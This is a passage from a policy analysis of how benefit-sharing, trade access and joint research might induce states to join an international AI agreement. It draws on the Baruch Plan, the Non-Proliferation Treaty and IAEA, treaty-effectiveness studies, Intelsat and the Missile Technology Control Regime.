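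Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. The plan also offered little compensation. The economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear, so a share in the authority's work was a distant and uncertain benefit. After 1953, American policy turned to sharing civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint.

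The Baruch Plan is a single case, and its failure had so many causes that it would be unfair to blame joint ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers of 1946 had more incompatible interests than those of today, which should make a joint project easier now. But private companies develop most AI, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. AI also already has great economic value, and its development is harder to verify. The plan's clearest lesson for AI is that a lagging state will probably reject a joint institution if it must open itself to inspection and stop development before the leader gives up its advantage.

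### Shared safety research

Most of these objections apply less to research into making AI safe. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers, give them large amounts of compute, and negotiate access to companies' models. It could study existing models, so it would need no exemption from limits on training, and frontier companies could continue any work the agreement allowed.

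The main difficulty with a joint project would be access, because researchers with access to a company's model might copy it or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest giving researchers only the access their work requires. People who test a model for dangerous abilities can often use the same kind of connection as customers. Those who study its inner workings need its parameters, the numbers that training produces, but could often use an older and less sensitive model. A joint project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier AI, where their work may be most useful. Ho and colleagues suggest that some could hold positions in both.

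Safety research carries some risk. Stafford and colleagues found that making a dangerous system somewhat safer can tempt a state to use it. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, so safety research is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary development.

Joint safety research is a weak incentive to join an agreement because its results are most valuable when everyone uses them. Ho and colleagues want a joint project to publish its safety findings worldwide, so a state can benefit without joining. To attract members, they suggest letting members jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, as CERN does. That might help, but such by-products are unlikely to persuade a reluctant government to accept inspections.

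Shared research could also help by changing what governments believe. A leader that thinks a race dangerous enough will prefer an agreement, as in the earlier example. American and Chinese officials might dismiss each other's estimates of the danger, but both might believe a finding that their own scientists had helped to produce. The finding could also be that the danger is smaller than they had feared, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

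### Why shared benefits and trade look more promising

Benefit-sharing and trade mostly use things that already exist, so a state could start receiving chips, model access or tariff-free trade soon after it joined. With joint research, it would have to wait for a new laboratory to succeed. A supplier can also stop deliveries, or close its market, if a member breaks the rules. The member therefore has a continuing reason to comply, which it does not get from a discovery it has already received.

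The supplier also gives up less. A company that sells access to a model running on its own computers keeps its methods and the model's parameters secret, and may gain customers. In a joint laboratory, it would have to reveal much of what makes it competitive.

Trade can also give states that don't need help with AI a reason to join. A rich country with good models of its own may care little about donated compute but a great deal about its exports. Scholefield and colleagues think that certification with trade restrictions could be a powerful incentive if frontier states such as the United States and China adopted it together. They compare it to the European Union's AI Act, which keeps AI systems that break its rules out of the European market. The comparison is loose, because market access under the Act depends on the AI system itself rather than on whether the state it comes from is certified.

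These advantages are real, but the approaches are closer than a simple ranking implies. Shared models can spread dangerous abilities just as joint research can. Ho and colleagues suggest that a body distributing advanced AI might have to exclude states likely to use it for non-peaceful purposes, though some of these may be the states the agreement most needs. Benefit-sharing also does little for a frontier state, which already has the technology and would be supplying it. The ranking is therefore most convincing for states that mainly use other countries' AI. The United States and China would have to join mainly to secure each other's restraint, which neither shared benefits nor trade could easily replace.

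### Evidence from past treaties

Much of the optimism about trade rests on a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022). In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explains that the team worked for ten years, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these reported enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. The team analysed 53 treaties.

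The team sorted the treaties into six fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The team had announced in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare policy fields and enforcement mechanisms, so it is less likely to have chosen these comparisons because the results were striking.

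Some treaties were associated with harm. After countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, human rights practices worsened, child labour increased and health did not improve. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may have signed the convention for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they would face few consequences for breaking their promises. An AI agreement that pays states for signing could have the same problem. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, was associated with less child labour.

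The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance:

- **Enforcement**, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results.
- **Complaint procedures** were not.
- **Oversight** was not.
- **Transparency rules** were not.

This matters for AI because most proposals rely heavily on oversight, and inspections may achieve little unless states that fail them face consequences. Treaties on trade and finance worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. Scholefield and colleagues treat the two findings as one when they report that treaties have been more effective if they concern trade or finance "and contain enforcement mechanisms".

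Smaller negotiations also produced better results, particularly those with fewer than about five countries. Treaties from economic organisations had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Effects were strongest when measured from signing, weaker from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiating and signing a treaty changes behaviour more than the law itself does. Another possibility is that governments sign treaties when they have already decided to change.

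The success of trade treaties does not show that trade would make a security treaty work. Countries that sign a trade treaty usually want more trade, and the treaty gives it to them. An AI agreement would offer trade benefits in return for commitments that many members would prefer to avoid. A country might refuse to let a rival inspect its AI projects even if it would get better trade terms for agreeing.

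The comparison between fields may also overstate how well trade treaties work relative to others. Governments tend to sign them with countries they already expect to trade with more, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Their effects are also much easier to measure than those of security treaties, which succeed when an attack or an arms race does not happen. Poirier and Hoffman write that many of the other treaties have either failed or lacked rigorous study. The review also covered only treaties with more than two countries, so it left out the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are among the closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China.

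The finding on enforcement is more relevant, because losing access to a market is a kind of penalty. But Hoffman and colleagues measured whether treaties achieved their aims, and a penalty that makes members comply might also discourage other states from joining. They also grouped treaties by subject, so their comparison would count any success of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with non-members, under environment rather than trade. They did not compare security treaties with and without restrictions on trade with non-members.

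## Learning from the nuclear bargain: technology in return for restraint

The most important attempt to exchange technology for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Most of its members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the other members promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined, so it is an attractive model for an international AI agreement. But wide membership does not prove that the promise of technology persuaded states to join, and some of the shared technology may have made weapons easier to build.

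### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower set out the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Unlike the failed Baruch Plan, his proposal left nuclear industries under national control. Governments would give an international agency uranium and other fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The agency would guard the material and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower thought this could begin before governments had resolved their dispute over worldwide inspection. The material they contributed could no longer be used in bombs.

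The IAEA was founded in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. It never became the store of fuel that Eisenhower had described, largely because supplier governments preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States signed dozens of cooperation agreements, exported research reactors, trained foreign scientists and declassified technical information. Much of the sharing therefore happened years before there was a treaty to sign, and states could keep what they had learned without promising anything further.

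The treaty took effect in 1970. Only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 could join with their weapons, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All others had to join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Four articles contain the core of the exchange:

- Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that cover all their nuclear material. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards.
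- Under Article IV, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and undertake to help one another obtain it.
- Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The duties of the non-nuclear states are much more exact than the benefits they get in return. Safeguards cover things that inspectors can count. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). By contrast, Article IV does not specify how much help states should get, and Article VI sets no date for disarmament, so a state that thinks it has received too little cannot point to a missed target.

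### What the agency's help amounts to

The IAEA gives most of its help through a technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. A project might help a hospital offer radiotherapy, or control an insect pest by releasing sterilised males. According to the IAEA, the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security were the largest areas of spending in 2025.

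The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is small. Its resources totalled €135.4 million in 2024, up from €78.9 million in 2015, according to IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). That is about €900,000 for each recipient, roughly the price of thirty H100 chips. For 2026, the agency expected to have €129.1 million for technical cooperation and set aside €171.4 million in its regular budget for nuclear verification, according to IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

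Most of the money comes from members' voluntary contributions to a fund. The agency suggests each member's share. Members paid 95% of the €96 million target in 2024. The United States paid €23.7 million of this, while 50 of the 177 members paid nothing. Members paid 99.6% of the target for 2025, but the G77 (2025), a coalition of developing countries, complained that unfunded projects came to about €59 million, nearly 60% of the fund's budget.

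The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is a flawed inducement to sign the NPT, because a country can belong to the agency without joining the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel do. Recipients also resist further conditions. In its *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2026), the G77 objected to any conditions on technical cooperation and argued that even nuclear security should not be a prerequisite. That position is reasonable if the aim is to treat cancer in poor countries, but it means the agency's help gives a state little reason to accept restraint it would otherwise refuse.

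Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) disagree about what it is for. The G77 regards technology transfer as the agency's main function under its statute. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) observes that in practice one of its main purposes is to check that states are not building nuclear weapons. Members of an AI body that both inspected them and supplied them with technology would probably have the same argument every time the body set a budget.

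### Did the benefits bring states in?

Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's help as an example of benefit-sharing that encourages states to take part. Their case study describes the arrangement but does not test whether states would have joined without it.

The number of states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is poor evidence of whether the offer of technology persuaded them to join. A country with no reactors and no interest in weapons gave up almost nothing by signing, and it gained some assurance about its neighbours. It would probably have joined with no technology on offer. The few dozen states that could have built a bomb are better evidence.

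In the early 1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and also wanted power reactors. Canada insisted that it ratify the NPT before buying a Canadian reactor, which helped to persuade South Korea to ratify in 1975. Yet South Korea kept trying to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have let it extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. It gave up the purchase in 1976, only after the United States threatened the wider relationship on which South Korea's defence depended.

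Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that West Germany accepted non-nuclear status because the United States made military protection conditional on it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory. It received reactor fuel as compensation, but it also wanted security assurances, which Russia gave and later violated.

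The statistical evidence also favours security and pressure. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to pursue weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller found that states that depended heavily on the United States rarely started weapons programmes after American laws in the 1970s threatened to cut off aid to states seeking the bomb. Miller argues that sanctions look ineffective because the states they would hurt most give in before anyone imposes them. Neither study can fully separate the effect of protection or threats from other differences between America's allies and its enemies.

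Civilian benefits did matter to states that already had advanced technology. During the treaty negotiations, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would expose industrial secrets and put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. Article IV protected their right to a civilian industry, and in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the same inspections. Both made joining less of a commercial risk for these states. An AI agreement could offer similar assurances to middle powers with their own AI companies, whose governments may care more about equal treatment than about aid.

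### Did the help spread weapons capability?

Help with civilian nuclear technology can let a country build a bomb sooner. A research reactor produces plutonium in its used fuel, and people who learn to handle radioactive material in a civilian laboratory can use the same skills in a military one. Political scientists have tried to measure how much this help contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons.

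Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to compare the number each country had accumulated with its later decisions about weapons. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, particularly if they were involved in military disputes. Fuhrmann argues that trained scientists and working reactors make a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed. A leader may accept civilian help without intending to build a bomb, then be tempted years later when a threat appears.

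Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) distinguishes more sharply between "sensitive" nuclear assistance and ordinary civilian cooperation. Sensitive assistance means help with designing weapons, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. France gave such help to Israel, and China gave it to Pakistan. Kroenig found that states that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but he found no such effect for civilian cooperation. He pressed this point against Fuhrmann in a 2010 exchange in *International Security*, and Fuhrmann defended his conclusion that ordinary cooperation is dangerous too. They differ partly because Kroenig studied which states succeed in getting a bomb, whereas Fuhrmann also studied which states begin to try.

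Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own assistance programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, from other kinds of help. States that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to have weapons programmes. If the help contributed to those programmes, sending technology through an international body with its own inspectors was not enough to make it safe.

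All three studies face the difficulty that a state already interested in weapons has an extra reason to seek civilian help, which can make the help look more dangerous than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 countries out of 100 are interested in a bomb, and that five of those will start a weapons programme whether or not they receive civilian help, while no other country will. Eight of the 10 seek and receive help, compared with 30 of the other 90. Four of the 38 countries with help then start a programme, or about 11%, compared with one of the 62 without it, or under 2%. Help appears to make a weapons programme more than six times as likely, though in this example it has no effect. Researchers try to correct for such differences between countries, but they cannot observe a government's private intentions.

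Miller challenges the broader link between civilian nuclear power and weapons in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb. But he argues that it also draws foreign attention, so others are more likely to notice a parallel weapons programme, and that it gives the country something to lose if suppliers cut it off. He finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons.

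The results are also fragile. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a different judgement about one or two cases can change a finding. Mark Bell retested many of the explanations in this literature in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that few held up well or helped predict which states would seek weapons.

Kroenig's distinction is still the best guide for policy, because both physics and statistics support it. A plant that separates plutonium supplies the hardest part of a bomb to make, while a radiotherapy machine does not. Fuhrmann's warning about temptation is harder to confirm, but it should worry designers of an AI agreement, since a recipient's intentions can change long after it receives the technology.

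### How suppliers tightened access

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, both for peaceful use. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty.

The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven countries, including France, which was still outside the NPT, began meeting in 1975. The group published common export guidelines in 1978. Suppliers agreed to be especially cautious with enrichment and reprocessing technology, but a country outside the NPT could still buy a reactor if it accepted inspections of that reactor, even if it had other facilities that were not inspected.

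The group closed this gap in 1992, when it made safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities a condition of supply. Nuclear trade then became something close to an excludable benefit, more than two decades after the treaty took effect. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, but both had returned to civilian rule and ended their nuclear rivalry by then, so the trade rule may have had little influence on their decisions.

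Many developing countries saw the tighter rules as a breach of Article IV, because a group of exporters had narrowed what the treaty seemed to promise them. In its 2026 statement, the G77 still objected to delays and denials of equipment for technical cooperation projects. Restricting dangerous technology makes the exchange safer but less valuable to the states that accepted it in good faith.

In 2008, after three years of American diplomacy, the suppliers made an exception for India and allowed nuclear exports to it, although it had tested weapons again in 1998 and still refused to join the treaty. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, kept the other eight outside them to use as it chose, and promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing. Supporters argued that some inspection of Indian reactors was better than none, and that India had been careful not to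 pass its technology on. Critics pointed out that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons.

The exception for India weakened the incentive to join the treaty because it made staying outside much more attractive. India got much of the trade that members enjoyed and kept its bombs. Few states could repeat this, since India was a huge market and Washington wanted it as a partner against China. Pakistan has not obtained the same terms from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the states with the most to offer are also the ones whose participation matters most. If an AI agreement denied advanced chips to non-members, its members would be similarly tempted to make a private deal with a large, friendly outsider.

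### The treaty in 2026

Members meet roughly every five years to review the NPT. Diplomats from 130 states did so in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had dropped language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome disastrous for the treaty system.

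The failure is easy to overstate. Members still expressed support for the treaty, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each deadlocked over a single regional dispute. Goodman thinks review conferences should avoid focusing on such disputes. However, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which together make up the whole bargain.

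Iran is the more serious test. It is a member of the treaty, but in 2002 an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and inspectors have not been able to enter the damaged sites since. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of fighting, and in June it told its board that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year (IAEA, 2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant between June and mid-November. Iran said it remained committed to resuming wider inspections but would not discuss them while the United States threatened further attacks. Some members of its parliament have submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to PressTV's *Iranian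 lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

People draw opposite lessons from Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran's critics say it used the right to peaceful technology as cover and left inspectors' questions unanswered, while its government says it admitted inspectors and was bombed anyway by two nuclear-armed states. Whoever is right, other governments can see that membership did not protect Iran from attack, and that everyone knows where inspected sites are. A state asked to register its data centres under an AI agreement could fear making them targets. Chips and cheap access to models would hardly make up for that risk, so the agreement might also need a promise not to attack declared facilities.

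The IAEA is short of money. In June 2026 the EU (2026) said it was deeply concerned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. If one body handles both inspections and assistance, late payments from members can cause both to fail.

### How far the analogy carries

Nuclear suppliers can offer a useful product while withholding the most dangerous part of the technology. The Bushehr reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, whereas weapons usually need about 90%. A country can import such fuel and return it after use without ever owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

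Civilian and military enrichment are not fully separate. A country that enriches natural uranium to 4.5% for reactor fuel has already done about three-quarters of the work of reaching the 90% used in bombs. But inspectors know which plants to watch, can weigh the uranium, and can judge its enrichment on a fixed physical scale.

General-purpose AI models have no comparable dividing line. The same parameters may help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the parameters can retrain it to comply. The recipient can also copy the parameters easily, so an inspector who finds one copy cannot rule out others. The nearest equivalent to imported reactor fuel is access to a model that stays on the supplier's computers. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI, but a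 country could likewise use the same chips for hospital software or for cyberattacks.

The two bargains would also restrain different states. The NPT let the five leading powers keep their weapons and asked everyone else not to build any. Article VI committed the five to negotiate about disarmament, but they still have their arsenals more than half a century later. An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders first. The nuclear experience is therefore most useful for deciding what to offer user states and middle powers. It offers little guidance on persuading the United States or China to stop developing a technology in which it already leads. It does suggest that a vague promise by the leaders to give up their advantage later would not satisfy the other states for long.

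Eisenhower also had more direct control over what he was offering, because the American government owned the country's fissile material. Private companies own today's leading American models, so a government that promised model access to treaty members would have to buy it, subsidise it or compel the companies to provide it. Those companies already sell access to customers in many countries that have signed no agreement. To make access a reason to join, governments would have to offer members something better than they can already buy, or stop their own companies from selling to outsiders.

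## Learning from space: shared services and shared claims

Governments have shared the benefits of space in several ways. In UN treaties, they declared that space should benefit every country. Intelsat, an international organisation, sold satellite links to most of the world. Missile exporters offered possible trade in space technology to countries that gave up large missiles. Since 2020, the United States has opened its Moon programme to states that accept a set of principles. These arrangements differ mainly in what a state loses by staying out.

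### Declaring that space is for everyone

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids states to claim the Moon or any other part of space as territory. Under Article I, states must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. The article does not specify how much states must share or with whom, and it creates no body to collect contributions. A country that launches a weather satellite can argue that publishing forecasts meets this duty, and no country has ever paid a penalty for sharing too little.

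The treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN space office's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (UNOOSA, 2025). Two more states have since joined, and all the main space powers belong. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to restrain each other because both feared bombs in orbit and a scramble for territory on the Moon, and the benefit clause required them to give up almost nothing.

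The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further. It describes the Moon and its resources as the "common heritage of mankind", an idea that diplomats were also applying to deep-seabed mining. Its parties promise to set up an international regime for extracting lunar resources when extraction is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably. The regime must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

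Only 17 states are parties. The United States, Russia and China never signed, while France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024.

A spacefaring state that joined the Moon Agreement would have accepted an obligation of unknown size, because it would have had to negotiate its share of the benefits later, with many states that had not helped pay for the rockets. Its companies could not have known on what terms they might mine. At Senate hearings in 1980, Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer for a group of space-settlement enthusiasts called the L5 Society, attacked the agreement as a threat to free enterprise and private property. Neil Hosenball, the NASA lawyer who had negotiated it, failed to persuade the senators to support ratification. Joining would also have done little more to restrain the United States' rivals, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already banned territorial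 claims. Most developing countries stayed out too, perhaps because a share of lunar mining was worth nothing unless the countries able to mine had joined.

Developing countries then spent years asking the UN for a firmer right to benefit from space. The General Assembly responded in December 1996 with a declaration that urges states to pay particular attention to poorer countries' needs but leaves states "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in cooperation. The American position has not softened, and in April 2026 the US delegate argued that space needs no further legally binding agreements on fundamental issues, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

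Like the Outer Space Treaty, Miotti's draft AI treaty makes a good-faith promise to spread benefits. Such a clause gives states no reason either to join or to stay out. A promise to share unspecified future profits from AI would probably meet the same resistance as the Moon Agreement did. Negotiators could reduce that resistance by agreeing in advance how much to share, which is easier for AI than for lunar mining because AI already earns money.

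### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat offered its members a service they could use within a few years. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a single global network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

Members supplied capital and paid for the satellite circuits they used. Each member's share of the capital and votes depended on its share of the traffic. In a simplified example, a country with 5% of the traffic would supply 5% of the capital, cast 5% of the votes and receive 5% of the money returned to investors. It would pay the same charge for a circuit as any other member. If its traffic grew to 8% of the total, it would have to invest more, but it would also gain votes.

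Intelsat members could own ground stations and had free access to its inventions and technical data. Their companies could compete for contracts. Countries that owned no share could still pay to use the satellites. In 1971 the Soviet Union, which was not a member, agreed to run one circuit of the Moscow–Washington hotline through Intelsat.

At first the United States held 60.1% of the votes, partly because the founders estimated use from telephone traffic and counted long-distance domestic calls, including those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below half. COMSAT, a private company Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

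The other founders had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, an extra 8.5% was enough, which was exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia held together. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

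European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. New agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% regardless of how much the United States used the system, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and set out a procedure for approving separate regional systems.

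The United States did not need foreign money. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares and ordered the first satellite before the founding agreement existed. But American leaders wanted to win favour in developing countries during the Cold War, and they expected that if the telephone company AT&T were left alone, it would build a network that mainly linked rich countries. They also needed foreign cooperation, because a satellite call requires a ground station at each end.

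The Soviet Union launched Intersputnik in 1971 as a rival to Intelsat. Each member had one vote, however much it used the system, yet the organisation stayed small. At the start of 2025 it had 26 parties, while UNOOSA counted 149 in the treaty organisation that succeeded Intelsat. Cold War loyalties explain part of this difference, but many non-aligned countries also chose the larger network over an equal vote in the smaller one.

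Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then lost customers to domestic satellites, regional systems and, in the 1990s, fibre-optic cables. Its rules forbade charging different prices in different places, so when it had to cut prices in rich countries to compete, it had to cut them in poor countries too. Rich members lost interest in supporting it, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the United States' political motive for doing so. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

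### Keeping control of the rockets

Intelsat spread ground stations around the world but left launching to the United States. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, so sharing rockets would have been far more dangerous than sharing telephone circuits. Ground stations also had some military value. In 1972 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling one to China because it would improve China's military communications.

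American control of launches also protected Intelsat from competition. From 1965, American policy was to withhold help from foreign communications satellites outside the Intelsat system. When France and West Germany built the two Symphonie satellites, the United States launched them in 1974 and 1975 on condition that their owners did not use them commercially. Many Europeans concluded that they needed their own rocket. The result, Ariane, first flew in 1979 and later won a large share of the world's commercial launches.

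A supplier can use a scarce service to discourage rivals, but this gives customers a reason to stop depending on that supplier. An AI agreement that denied chips to outsiders would likewise give them a reason to build their own, though building advanced chips may take them longer than it took Europe to build a rocket.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They argue that Intelsat shows a leading state can share a commercially and strategically important technology and benefit from doing so. They think weighted votes could make such a project acceptable to the United States while giving allies real influence. They also think that starting with a few countries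 and a temporary agreement would save time. Intelsat took only two years to set up once Congress had acted.

They also see an advantage in steering a technology early. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat chose geostationary ones, which stay above the same point on Earth and work with simpler stations that poorer countries could afford. An AI project might likewise favour safer or more widely useful systems.

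Forethought presents Intelsat as a promising model for designing a joint AGI project, without claiming that such a project would be desirable. MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) proposes a specific design, in which a small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training anywhere else. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress that he does not plan to pursue. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests a less ambitious alternative, in which investors around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI, and argues that this would be more practical if AGI is close.

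There is a fairly good case that an agreement modelled on Intelsat would attract American allies. They would get access to the technology and some say over it. They also have more bargaining power than in 1964, because the United States relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch lithography machines. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that this power could also slow the negotiations, because allies may hold out for better terms.

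Intelsat is a much weaker precedent for an agreement that limits AI. Its members gave up little except the freedom to build rival satellite systems, which most could not have built anyway. They did not have to open military sites to inspectors or stop their companies from developing better products. Intelsat also left out the Soviet Union, and the space race continued. A project founded by democracies would leave out China, and its ban on other frontier training would restrain Chinese developers only if China agreed to it. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but they think a small group of allies would be much more feasible, particularly because AGI would have greater military uses than satellites did. A project that trained its own frontier models would also face the problems of any joint laboratory, such as leaks and being exempt from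 the limits it set for others.

The American motives may not apply to AI either. In the 1960s the United States expected its technological lead to shrink, so it was willing to give up later influence in return for early control. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to do the same. The United States also needs foreign customers less for AI than it did for international telephone service, which required users in other countries. American companies can use AI at home whether or not anyone abroad does.

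### Space technology in return for giving up missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) came closer to exchanging access for restraint than Intelsat, which did not require members to give up missiles. Seven Western governments created the MTCR in 1987 as an informal understanding about exports, and it now has 35 members. They apply the strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and normally refuse to export them. These controls cover space launchers as well as missiles because the hardware is nearly the same.

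Membership gives no right to buy anything. But in September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would consider exports to members' peaceful launch programmes case by case and would not support new launchers in countries outside the regime. The administration generally expected new members to give up offensive missiles above the threshold. American law also allowed sanctions on foreign companies that traded in missile technology. The best evidence on whether this combination worked comes from four countries that joined between 1993 and 2001.

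Argentina was developing the Condor II, a missile meant to carry 500 kg about 1,000 km, with money from Egypt and Iraq. President Carlos Menem ended the project in the early 1990s, and Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993. Its new civilian space agency went on to build scientific satellites with NASA. Argentina seems to have given up a missile and gained help with its space program, as the exchange intended, but Menem had other reasons to end the project. He wanted American goodwill during an economic crisis and firmer civilian control over the air force, which ran the project, and Egypt had already withdrawn.

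**South Africa**, with Israeli help, had built a space launcher that could also have served as a ballistic missile. The United States imposed sanctions on South Africa's state arms company in 1991. The government cancelled the launcher in 1993, agreed the next year to dismantle what remained, and joined the regime in 1995. By then it had already destroyed its six nuclear bombs, Cuban troops had left Angola, and the launcher had little prospect of making a profit. Sanctions probably hastened a decision that the government already had good reasons to make.

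**Brazil** is the clearest case of a country that joined to get technology. Export refusals had delayed its satellite launcher for years, and it hoped membership would reopen foreign supplies. It also had less use for missiles because its rivalry with Argentina had ended. Brazil put a civilian agency in charge of its space program in 1994 and joined the regime in 1995, and the United States let it keep the launcher. But membership brought less than Brazil had hoped. The launcher failed in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 it exploded on the ground and killed 21 people. A deal to let American rockets use Brazil's launch site stalled in the Brazilian Congress after 2000, largely over sovereignty, and the two governments reached a new one only in 2019.

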